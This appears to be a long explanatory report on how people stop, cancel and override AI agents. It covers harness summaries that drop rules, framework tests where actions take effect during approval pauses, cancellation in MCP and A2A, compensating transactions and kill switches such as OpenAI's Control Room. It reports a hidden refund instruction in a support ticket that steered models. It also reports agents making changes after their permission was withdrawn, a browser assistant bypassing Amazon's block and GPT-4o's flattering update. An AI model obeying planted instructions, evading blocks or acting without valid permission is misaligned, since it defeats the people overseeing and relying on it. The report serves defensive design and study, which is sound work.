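Yue's explanation is plausible, since summaries can change the restrictions in a conversation. Joshi recommends that a harness reload standing rules from their original file after every summary and keep the person's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit. Even with both measures, one very large pasted text can use up the whole limit, and a decision the person made by clicking an option may disappear because it isn't typed text. A rule enforced by the harness, such as required approval for deletions, would have survived the summary unchanged.

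The stop messages didn't halt the run, which is a separate failure. The screenshot doesn't show whether the harness held them back or the model received them and carried on. Either way, a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation, because people need it most when the model has misunderstood their instructions, lost them or never received them.

### Four guarantees behind a stop control

A cooperative model isn't enough either, because the software around it may already have started an action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tests whether that software really holds actions back when a person intervenes. Khan calls an action's result outside the assistant an effect, and the effects that a control is meant to hold back "gated" effects. The names and documentation of common stop controls imply four guarantees:

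1. While a run is waiting for approval, none of its gated effects takes place.
2. If the person rejects an action, it never takes place.
3. If the run resumes after a pause, each effect takes place at most once.
4. Once the person or program that ordered a stop sees that the run has ended, no further effect takes place. The same applies after a timeout.

For example, if the family refuses a payment of 140 euros, the second guarantee means the bank never receives it. If they approve it, the third means the bank doesn't receive it twice.

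Khan counts an effect as taking place at the commit point, so a tool can keep calculating after a cancellation without breaking the fourth guarantee, as long as it sends nothing. A payment that the bank accepted before the stop doesn't break it either. None of the four guarantees sets a time limit, so an approval request can stay open all weekend without breaking any of them.

No vendor promised these guarantees in a formal specification. Khan infers them partly from the wording of documentation. For example, the documentation for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, describes a control that pauses "graph execution" and waits for outside input. The control pauses only one branch, though a reader would expect it to pause the whole run. Khan leaves it to the maintainers to say which gaps are bugs and which are design choices.

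### The test of six frameworks

Khan wrote small test programs for six open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses. The programs used no language model. Each contained a single control, such as an approval request, and logged every effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation.

The most serious failure arises when a harness runs two actions at once. Suppose the household assistant has to ask before paying but may message the plumber freely, and the model requests both actions in one reply:

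1. The harness starts the payment and the message as parallel branches of the same step.
2. The payment branch reaches its approval request and pauses.
3. The message branch has nothing to wait for, so it tells the plumber that the family has paid.
4. The step ends, and the approval request appears on the family's phone.
5. The family answers no, but the plumber already has the message.

The effect takes place before anyone can respond, so a faster answer wouldn't help. Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that request approval before acting. Two of the five are the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, so the result covers four independent designs. The sixth framework, CrewAI, requests feedback only after a tool has run.

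The table shows whether an effect took place when it shouldn't have:

| Framework | During an approval pause | A second time after resuming | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | Yes |
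| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for tools on a separate thread | No; it rejects time limits on tools that it can't interrupt |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | The effect takes place first, and only then does the timeout error appear |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The repeated effects occur because LangGraph resumes by rerunning the interrupted part of the program from its beginning, including anything that part did before asking for approval. The three frameworks without this fault keep a record of completed work.

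Whether cancelling stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. Python can interrupt a tool written as an asynchronous function, which regularly hands back control, but it can't interrupt one that is busy on a separate thread. In the JavaScript version, even asynchronous tools kept running after being cancelled. A person who presses Cancel can't see how the tool was written or whether it is still running.

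Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records every completed step so that long-running programs can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat effects after resuming, but a parallel action still took place during an approval pause. A tool that was already running finished its work after a cancellation unless it regularly reported back to the engine, which is how it receives the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour.

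Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval request, to check that the parallel-action failure wasn't peculiar to hand-written examples. All 577 effects that ran in parallel with the request in the same step took place during the pause. All 363 effects that came after the request on its own branch waited for the answer, as did all 331 parallel effects due in a later step. The failure was therefore confined to the step containing the approval request.

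### Runs with real models

The test programs show that the frameworks allow this failure. To find out whether models trigger it, Khan ran four models 300 times each across three tasks, with LangGraph carrying out the actions. An effect took place during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with gpt-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless lookup, the effect took place during the pause.

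That last result is largely due to the set-up, which put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. Judging by the random workflows, an action behind its own approval request would have waited. The figure of 215 therefore mainly measures how often these models request several things at once, on tasks that Khan wrote and then selected because they tend to produce this pattern. Across all ten tasks in an earlier part of the study, gpt-4o combined the calls in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

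The pattern was rarer on more realistic work. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Sikaroudi also used. In 71 of them the model requested at least one gated action, but never alongside a harmless lookup. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with gated actions, but Claude never did. Khan concludes that the everyday danger is latent, meaning it exists but rarely shows.

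A model that usually works one step at a time may not do so on every task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each required two separate changes, such as merging code and announcing it, the model requested both changes at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause a model to make simultaneous requests. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in 7 and a Gemini model in none. In all 121 cases, the refund took place during the approval pause.

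Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures. Five were about approval requests in parallel branches, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None described an action taken while the user was still deciding, though a user might not notice such an action. The study is a single-author preprint, and gpt-4o, which had the most leaks, dates from 2024. The framework results are the stronger part of the study because the test programs produce the same results each time and others can rerun them without access to a model.

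### A gate outside the harness

Khan argues that when an approval request pauses only its own branch, a designer who wants parallel actions has only three options. The framework can hold every other branch that has an effect, which gives up the parallelism. It can let some effects through during the pause. Or a component that doesn't follow the step's schedule can check each effect just before it happens. This component could be part of the framework, but Khan built it as a separate program, SoundGate, so that it would work with any framework.

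A short piece of code around each tool submits the action to the gate, along with an identifier for the run and one for the action. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If the person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until the person decides.
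5. Otherwise it releases the action, and only then does the tool carry it out.

The faults in the frameworks remain. A tool on a separate thread keeps running after a cancellation, but the gate blocks its action when the tool submits it. The gate also doesn't track which actions depend on each other. It would hold the message to the plumber only if the family had also marked messages as needing approval.

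Each payment needs its own identifier, which must stay the same when the harness repeats a step. If the harness gives the repeated payment a new identifier, the gate treats it as a new payment and can release it a second time. If the payments for two piano lessons share an identifier, the gate blocks the second payment.

In Khan's tests, the gate blocked every violation in all six frameworks and every leak in the 1,200 runs with real models. It also let through all 20 changes in 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, typically adding about a millisecond per change. Twenty episodes are too few to show whether the gate affects how often an agent completes its task.

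These results depend on every effect passing through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool acts as before and nobody receives a warning. The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly by blocking all of the assistant's network connections except the one to the gate. The forgotten tool then fails with an error, which the developer will probably notice. Khan tested this on Linux with the five Python frameworks. A tool could still write a file to a shared folder from which another program sends it, so such routes need their own restrictions.

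The gate fails closed, which Khan considers the right choice for irreversible actions. A held action can wait forever if nobody answers, but a separate timer can reject it after a set period. The gate can't recall an action it has already released.

### Cancellation requests and orphaned work

When a tool runs on another company's server, the harness can only ask that server to stop. The Model Context Protocol (2026), usually called MCP, is a public standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Under its July 2026 revision, a server that receives a cancellation "should" stop the work, free the resources and send no response to the original request. In such standards, "should" marks a recommendation that allows exceptions. The official MCP site also lets servers ignore a cancellation, and an earlier draft of the protocol gives as examples cancellations of unknown or already completed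 requests.

A server that stops work on a cancelled request sends no response, so the harness can't tell whether it stopped before or just after making a payment, for example. For long-running tasks, the Model Context Protocol (2025) defined a separate cancellation request that returns the task's final state, which gives the harness at least some information.

The draft is stricter about connections over the web, where the server "must" treat closing the connection as a cancellation. But it still only recommends that the server stop the work.

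MCP Ruby SDK's *Cancellation*, the documentation of a software library for the protocol, describes cancellation as cooperative. The library gives a tool an object that shows whether someone has cancelled, and a long-running tool has to keep checking it because the library doesn't forcibly end the tool's code. If the tool's author left out the check, the tool runs to the end and the library only withholds the response.

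With the MCP Ruby SDK, a cancellation can reach the server before the request it refers to, because the SDK may send the two over separate connections at nearly the same time. The server then doesn't recognize the request's number and may ignore the cancellation, so the request can run in full when it arrives. The SDK reports the call as cancelled on the assistant's side whichever arrives first, so a user could see "cancelled" while a payment goes ahead.

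The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one agent hand a task to another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes an operation for cancelling a task, but it also defines an error for tasks that an agent can't cancel. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for Google's version of the operation, says that the caller should expect no more updates about the task "if supported". But if the household assistant had handed the roof repair to another company's agent, that agent could stop sending updates and still confirm the scaffolding.

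Khan compares such leftover work with a problem about forty years old. In a remote procedure call, a program asks another machine to run code and waits for the result. If the caller crashes or gives up, the other machine may keep working even though nobody is waiting for the result. Engineers call this work an orphan. It wastes computing power and can change data after the caller has moved on or restarted the job.

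There are several established remedies:

- The caller keeps a record of its calls and, after a restart, asks the other machines to end any that are still running.
- Each call has a time limit, and the remote machine has to obtain an extension to continue beyond it.
- Each period of work has a number, and the machine that stores the data refuses changes that carry an old number.

The last remedy works even if nobody finds or stops the orphan, because the orphan's changes no longer have any effect, much as Khan's gate rejects actions from a cancelled run. For this to help a family, the mail service or the rental firm would have to make the check, which neither MCP nor A2A requires.

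### A checklist for the Stop button

Stopping an assistant is an everyday act. In about three weeks of one person's use, Joshi's harness logged at least 40 turns that the person had stopped, compared with 320 that finished. Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions includes a set of conditions that a stop should meet, which can serve as a checklist. The last column gives the results for Joshi's own harness:

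| Question | How it can go wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harness start no new tool and send no new model request after the stop? | It checks for a stop only once per step, and another tool starts | Passed |
| Does it withdraw open approval requests? | Someone taps "Allow" on an old request, and the action runs | Passed |
| Do sub-agents stop too, and report who stopped them? | They carry on with their part of the task | Passed |
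| Does the model later receive a true account? | It reads that a person refused an action, when the stop had merely closed the request | Failed |
| Does the program shut down properly? | It crashes on exit and skips its final tasks | Failed |
| Does stopped work stay stopped after a restart? | The harness takes the stop for a crash and continues the task | Not confirmed by a test |

An accurate account of the interruption matters because the model uses it to decide what to do next. If the family stops a run while a payment is waiting for approval, and the model later reads "denied, do not retry", it may never pay a bill that the family only wanted to postpone. It is more dangerous for the harness to report a completed command as aborted, as Joshi's did, because the model may run the command again and repeat its effect.

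That case also shows that the first question is incomplete. The harness passed because it started nothing new after the stop. Khan's fourth guarantee is stricter, because it rules out any effect after the harness reports the stop. A builder should therefore also ask whether the harness ends running tools, or at least reports that they are still running. The same question applies to timeouts. In one run, Joshi's harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command finished anyway and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

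Joshi recommends testing a stop at every stage of a run: before the harness sends a request, while the model is replying, while an approval request is open, while a tool is running and while the harness is waiting to retry after an error. During that last wait, a harness may mistake a stop for another failure. Some faults depend on timing and appear only occasionally, so Joshi repeats the approval-request test thirty times. One of the harness's own stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

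## What stopping and revoking cannot undo

Stopping an assistant or revoking its permissions doesn't undo what it has already done. Whether the family can still repair the result depends on the kind of action. Zhou and Zhang point out that a refund may make up for a purchase but can't reverse a disclosure.

### Four kinds of action

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, calls an action reversible if a second action exactly restores the earlier state. An action is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a follow-up can leave things acceptable. It is irreversible if no follow-up can do that, or only at a prohibitive cost. Many everyday services also offer a reversal that expires, which makes a fourth kind:

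| Kind | Household example | What the family can do after the commit point |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Moving a file to another folder | Move it back |
| Reversible for a time | Deleting a message | Restore it from the bin before the deadline |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel room | Cancel it and get some or all of the money back |
| Irreversible | Sending the family's tax return to the plumber | Ask him to delete it |

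Deadlines for undoing an action vary widely. Gmail keeps deleted mail in its bin for 30 days, unless someone empties the bin sooner. For sent mail, Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists cancellation periods of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. After that, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, there is no other way to recall the message, so the commit point is the end of the delay. The Undo button appears in Gmail's window, so it may not help if an assistant sends the message from a provider's server.

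Some actions can be reversed only if the software prepares beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, splits each tool into a part that saves whatever a reversal would need, a part that makes the change, and a part that can restore the earlier state. Before overwriting a spreadsheet, for example, the assistant has to copy the old version. CoAgent marks external mail and payments as unrecoverable.

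A harness also needs a way to determine how reversible an action is before running it. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's maker label the tool as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that, under the protocol, such labels should not be trusted unless they come from a trustworthy source. The paper proposes that tools declare how reversible each call is, and it explicitly covers disclosure. Disclosure matters because reading a message leaves the mailbox unchanged but gives the provider a copy of the text.

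Reversal has received little research attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had a mechanism for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments.

### Compensating transactions

Databases can discard an unfinished change by putting the old values back. But standard recovery can't undo a change that has committed and only later turns out to be a mistake, as *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, addressed a related problem. A job that ran for hours could lock data that other jobs needed. They split such a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits separately, and gave each step a compensating transaction C. The system then guarantees that either all the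 steps run or, if the job ends after step j, the sequence is

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

A compensating transaction undoes the effect of a step without necessarily restoring the old data. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the assistant adds one, and other customers add three. Cancelling the assistant's reservation has to reduce the count from 44 to 43, because restoring the original 40 would also erase the other customers' three bookings.

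#### A half-booked trip

Suppose the family asks its assistant to book a night away within the card's 200-euro limit. The assistant plans three steps: a train out for 60 euros, a hotel room for 80 and a train home for 60. The railway charges 15 euros to cancel a ticket, and the hotel charges nothing until noon the day before. Someone says "stop" just after the assistant has booked the room.

| What happens next | Cost to the family | Result |
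|---|---|---|
| The assistant halts and nobody does anything more | 140 euros | A train out and a room, but no way home |
| It finishes the job | 200 euros | The whole trip |
| It rolls back | 15 euros | No trip |

If the family no longer wants the trip, halting costs 125 euros more than rolling back. If they still want it, halting means they have to buy the last ticket later, perhaps at a higher price. They can still roll back after a halt, but only until the hotel's deadline.

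A rollback would go like this:

1. The harness starts no new bookings and checks whether a request for the train home has already gone out.
2. If that request has timed out, the harness asks the railway what happened. Until it knows, it counts the 60 euros as possibly spent, as Zhou and Zhang recommend.
3. It cancels the room, using the booking number it saved earlier.
4. It cancels the train out and gets 45 euros back.
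5. It reports the 15-euro loss and anything it couldn't cancel.

In Garcia-Molina and Salem's design, the system records each step's compensating transaction when the step ends. An assistant should likewise save booking numbers and cancellation terms outside the conversation, so that they aren't lost if the conversation is later summarized.

The order of stopping and revoking matters too. If the family disconnects the assistant from the booking site right after saying "stop", the assistant can no longer cancel the room. It is usually better to stop the run, roll back and then revoke the permission. But if the assistant has been following instructions from a malicious email, the family should revoke first and cancel the bookings themselves.

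Rolling back everything may also be unnecessary. If the family objected only to the hotel, the assistant could return to a save-point after the first train booking, cancel the room and book a better one. The order of the original steps also affects the cost. If the assistant had booked the room first, stopping after that step would have cost nothing.

#### When compensation fails

A compensating transaction can fail, and repeating it may produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative method or handing the problem to a person. If the hotel's website rejects the cancellation, the assistant could email the hotel or ask the family to phone.

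Some compensations are weak. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a regretted letter with a second one that explains the problem, and note that it may be impossible to undo firing a missile. In the printed version of their paper, they add that the system doesn't notify anyone who has already seen the results of a cancelled step. If a grandmother saw the hotel in the shared calendar and bought a ticket to join the family, cancelling the room wouldn't cancel her ticket.

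In SagaLLM, which *POLAR* (2026) describes, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the task, so they are only as reliable as the model. Zhou and Zhang also note that classical methods recognize a repeated request by its fixed identifier. But after a timeout, an agent may change its plan and book a different hotel. The first hotel cannot recognize this as a repeat, and the family may end up with two rooms.

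### Checking permission again at the commit point

Refusing an action just before it takes effect takes less work than compensating for it afterwards. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the service that makes a change should check permission in the same indivisible step as the change.

Suppose the family approves the 80-euro room at 8:00 and withdraws the approval at 8:01, and the booking reaches the hotel at 8:02. A check of the approval at 8:00 passes. A later check that the room and price are unchanged also passes, because only the family's decision has changed. Checking the approval just before booking still leaves a brief gap in which the family could withdraw it. Checking and booking in a single step closes that gap.

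The final check covers five conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on, such as the cancellation terms, still hold.
- Anything that had to happen first has happened.
- The request matches what the person approved, including the hotel and the amount.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the task that the request belongs to.

A single approval has to meet all five conditions. Suppose Anna approves the room while cancellation is free. The hotel then drops free cancellation, and Ben approves the new terms but later withdraws his approval. Anna's approval is still in force and Ben's matches the current terms, so software that checked each condition separately could combine the two approvals and book the room on terms that neither parent currently approves.

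#### Evidence and costs

Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, that let an agent product go beyond an approval. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the product did. In the other five, the product still relied on the approval after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw could run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common the problem is across products.

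In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro also withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. The agent could learn of the withdrawal only by asking. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemma 4 still made the change in all 12 runs, and they received full marks because the benchmark checks only the final database.

Telling the agent that its permission has been withdrawn helps. In another test with 36 runs per condition, Sonnet completed 30 tasks without valid permission when it was not told and none when it was. But a person can withdraw permission after the agent last checks, so the service still has to verify that the permission is valid.

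A further test compared where the check takes place. The approval and the data belonged to separate services, and each combination ran 15 times with the same result every time:

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check, before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data has changed | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| Approval and data, just before the request | Refused | Change goes through |
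| Single-use reservation, used up in the same step as the change | Refused | Refused |

The approval service issues the reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action, to the service making the change. Like a lease, it can remain valid after a revocation until it expires, so a short lifetime is safer, but legitimate actions fail if the lifetime is too short. With 16 workers sharing one program, almost no actions finished within a tenth of a second, but about 99% finished within a second. When each worker had its own process, at least 95% finished within a tenth of a second.

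The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. The larger obstacle is adoption, because the hotel or bank has to perform the final check. The study is also a single-author preprint, and the services it protected were designed to refuse unauthorized changes. The method doesn't cover information the assistant has already disclosed, and it doesn't show whether other actions are still pending. Zhu and Wang address the second gap with a protocol for confirming that a withdrawn permission can have no further effect.

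### What the assistant keeps after disconnection

When Memory is on, information from connected Google apps may help personalize ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*. Since disconnecting the mailbox leaves memories, conversations and files in place, a family that wants to clear everything may need to look in several places:

| What remains | How to remove it |
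|---|---|
| A conversation that used the family's mail, with the mail data in it | Delete the conversation; archiving keeps both |
| A saved memory | Delete the memory |
| A file copy in Library or Space, ChatGPT's file stores | Delete that copy separately |
| A file in a project | Delete the file or the project |

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't erase it immediately. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or must keep it longer for security or legal reasons.

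In a company workspace, ChatGPT may also hold a synchronized copy of an app's data. OpenAI warns that restricting an app's direct actions doesn't necessarily limit what ChatGPT retrieves from that copy.

Mistral AI says that its simple connectors, including Gmail and Google Calendar, fetch data only when the user makes a request. Mistral keeps no persistent copy of the mail or calendar, so there is no stored copy to delete after the user disconnects. Its Knowledge Connectors work differently. Google warns that Gemini might still draw on past chats. Deleting Claude's access tokens doesn't by itself remove mail that Claude has already quoted in a conversation.

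None of these controls can delete copies held outside the provider. If the assistant has emailed a summary of the family's finances to an insurer, only the insurer can delete its copy.

### Delay, staging and caps

Since revocation can come too late, a safer design gives the family time before an action commits, or limits what the action can do.

A delay helps only if someone notices the action in time. Suppose a service holds each message for 30 seconds and a parent checks the phone every ten minutes. The chance that a check falls within the delay is 30 divided by 600, or 5%. A hold of slightly more than ten minutes would give the parent time to see and cancel any message. But if the assistant has to exchange four messages with a roofer, one after another, the holds add more than 40 minutes.

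Staging means preparing actions without committing them. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction system for agents, can roll back local changes such as file edits, but outside effects have to be delayed, audited or compensated. For the trip, the assistant could find both trains and the room, show the family the complete plan and book everything after one approval. The trip would be half-booked for seconds instead of perhaps a whole evening, but fares may rise while the plan waits. CoAgent has a similar drawback. It holds mail and payments until the agents ahead in its order have committed, so work that could have run in parallel has to wait.

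A cap limits the damage even if nobody is watching. The bank's 200-euro limit, for example, applies no matter how long revocation takes. But a larger legitimate purchase has to wait until a parent raises the limit. Caps work less well against disclosure, because one message can contain an entire tax return. Restricting which folders the assistant can read gives better protection, though the assistant then can't answer questions about the other folders.

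The family can reduce the slowdown by matching the delay to the kind of action. The assistant could move files immediately and move messages to the bin at a limited rate, but hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and ask before making a payment. If an evening's tidying involves 200 file moves and three outgoing emails, only the emails have to wait.

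## Override by administrators, connected services and providers

Other people can stop the family's assistant too, sometimes without asking the family and sometimes against its wishes. Each of them controls only part of the path from the model's reply to its effect:

| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace administrator | Work accounts, the connections they hold, and programs on the company's machines | An assistant that an employee runs privately on a personal phone |
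| Connected service | Requests to that service, if it can recognize the assistant | The run itself, and requests to other services |
| Provider | The model's replies, and any harness, scheduled task or stored token on the provider's servers | Programs already running on the user's computer, and orders that a shop or bank has accepted |
| Owner of the machine, for a model that runs locally | The model, the harness and the network connection | Jobs that outside services have already accepted |

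If the provider takes the model offline while the household assistant is booking the family's trip, the trip stays half-booked, just as it would if the family had stopped the assistant. But the family may not know about the stop, and the person who ordered it probably doesn't know about the trip. If the railway blocks the assistant instead, the assistant keeps running and may book the room anyway or look for a bus.

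### Assistants on the user's own machine

Some companies publish open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download. If a family runs such a model on its own computer, the company never sees the requests and so can't refuse them. It can remove the download page, but existing copies keep working.

Even if a user runs a harness such as OpenClaw locally, it can send its requests to a commercial model, whose provider can then stop the assistant by refusing to answer them.

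With a local model, the family has to rely on its control of the machine, where it can kill the processes, unplug the network cable or cut the power. An assistant with broad rights on that machine might be able to schedule its own restart, so it is safer to block its network access somewhere it can't change, such as the router. The bank and the mail service can also refuse a request, whichever model produced it.

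In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security similarly advises businesses to control the agents they run and use ordinary security measures to keep out agents run by others. He considers a universal kill switch nearly impossible to build today and compares the idea to shutting down the internet worldwide.

### Administrators' kill switches

Security companies sell administrators "kill switches" for agents. These products differ in what they stop, although the name suggests a single button that stops everything.

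Okta, whose software manages sign-ins for organizations, describes its kill switch as a manual procedure. Suppose an assistant at Anna's workplace starts sending customers the wrong invoices. The administrator has to disable three things:

1. The agent's record in Okta.
2. The application linked to the agent.
3. The authorization server associated with it.

The agent can then obtain no new tokens, but those it already holds stay valid until they expire. Unless the administrator revokes them as well, the agent may keep sending invoices until then. The third step may also stop too much, because any other agent that gets its tokens from the same authorization server would presumably lose access.

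Policy violations and unusual behaviour do not yet trigger Okta's switch automatically, though Okta intends to add this. The company tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written plan for responding by hand. If an assistant starts sending incorrect invoices overnight with nobody on duty, it will continue until someone stops it.

CrowdStrike, another security company, sells a tool that stops the running program. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, a security team can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. CrowdStrike's announcement, as reported by Cybernews, doesn't mention revoking credentials. If the tool doesn't revoke them, a second copy of the agent on an outside server could keep using a token for an outside mailbox. Okta's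 procedure ends the supply of tokens but leaves the program running, so a company would need both to be reasonably sure the agent had been stopped.

Administrators also have to know which agent to stop and when. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that finding the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did are harder than stopping it.

Preparation makes it easier to override an agent. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, advises administrators to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent workload its own identity. If Anna's assistant used her account, an administrator could stop it only by locking her out too. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, and a gateway that monitors for sudden jumps in the number of calls, unusually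 large data transfers or repeated refusals.

### Amazon against Perplexity

A connected service can refuse an assistant that the user has authorized. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, dispute whether the assistant must accept that refusal. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's signed-in account.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to its complaint, the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser presented itself to Amazon as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon said it put up a technical barrier in August, and within a day Perplexity released an update that bypassed it. Perplexity argued that an assistant working for a user should have the same access as the user, and accused Amazon of trying to protect its advertising business.

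A service can easily refuse an assistant that connects through OAuth, because the assistant's token identifies the app making the request. An assistant in a browser uses the person's own session, so the service has to work out from the assistant's behaviour or technical traces that a program is clicking. Amazon could not rely on its technical block without Perplexity's cooperation, so it asked a court to enforce the refusal.

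In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's Comet assistant from customers' password-protected accounts. The judge distinguished the user's permission from Amazon's and found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity lacked Amazon's permission. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month, which let the assistant continue. Both orders were interim, so neither settled whether a shop may turn away a customer's assistant.

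Under the district court's reasoning, the family's consent would be necessary but not sufficient. The family could authorize an assistant to order light bulbs, and the shop could still refuse to deal with the assistant, whether for a good reason such as fraud prevention or because it would prefer customers to use its own assistant. The family could still order the bulbs itself.

### When a provider withdraws a model

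A provider can withdraw a faulty model from all its users at once or replace it with an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because an update had made the model excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

OpenAI decided on the rollback itself and published the sequence in May 2025:

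1. It finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April.
2. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own checks had convinced it that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem.
3. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.
4. The restoration took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults along the way.

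Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the updated model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favourable test results from users and released it anyway.

When OpenAI removed the ChatGPT update, users lost any improvements they had liked but kept ChatGPT and their conversations. They had no say in either the update or its removal. A provider could act faster by refusing all requests to a faulty model, but then nobody would have a working assistant. OpenAI took a day because it kept the service running during the change.

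Neither method withdraws the assistant's permissions or undoes anything that users did on the faulty model's advice.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a much faster way to stop jobs, though only for its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop any of them from getting further output from a model. The system has three parts. The workload is the job a researcher runs, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The inference engine runs the model and produces its output. The Control Room service keeps the list of jobs and determines which may continue.

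ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the sequence in detail:

1. A researcher starts a job. Its code registers with Control Room and names the approved safety case that the job belongs to. A safety case is a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns a unique identifier.
3. The job attaches this identifier to every request for model output.
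4. Before answering a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the model produces its output.
5. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. The job's code keeps running and may ask for more output. The engine checks the identifier again, Control Room says no, and the engine refuses the request.

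According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, a job can use several models on different engines, and one engine can serve several jobs. Because the stop is tied to the job's identifier, it halts that job on every engine without affecting other jobs.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers constantly write and change the job code, and some of it has bugs. A stop built into that code might fail just when the code goes wrong. Nearly all the engines use a few common pieces of software that OpenAI manages centrally. Khan's gate also sits outside the program it has to stop, but it blocks effects, whereas Control Room blocks the model output that would lead to new effects. A command that the job started before Control Room stopped it could therefore still finish.

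If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it is back. According to Diario TI, this also applies if someone disables the service on purpose. At the time of the announcement, the fail-closed mode already covered all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. OpenAI also continuously searches its systems for engines that someone has started without Control Room or with the connection switched off, because these would bypass the controls.

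#### Why it takes up to 35 seconds

The engines handle too many requests to check each one with the central service, so a cache stores recent authorizations. Like a mailbox that caches token checks, an engine can therefore keep answering a stopped job until the stored authorization expires. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that model output ends at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order, so many stops should be quicker. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

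The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, and no outside body has confirmed it. It also doesn't apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI says the systems serving its customers are more centralized and already have ways to take a model down quickly, but Diario TI points out that OpenAI gives no times for them. A family that wants to stop its assistant can't use Control Room, and OpenAI hasn't said it would use it for them.

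### Detection, decision and execution

The 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. Before that, someone or something has to notice the problem and decide to stop the job, which can take hours. At OpenAI in September 2026, a monitoring system raised an alert about a training run within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run continued until someone stopped it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert.

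CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* gives a slightly shorter time for the alert, about 12 minutes, and attributes the long delay to confusion over whether the monitor should have stopped the run automatically. The delay divides roughly as follows:

| Phase | What happened in September | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An alert within 15 minutes | Faster or more sensitive monitoring |
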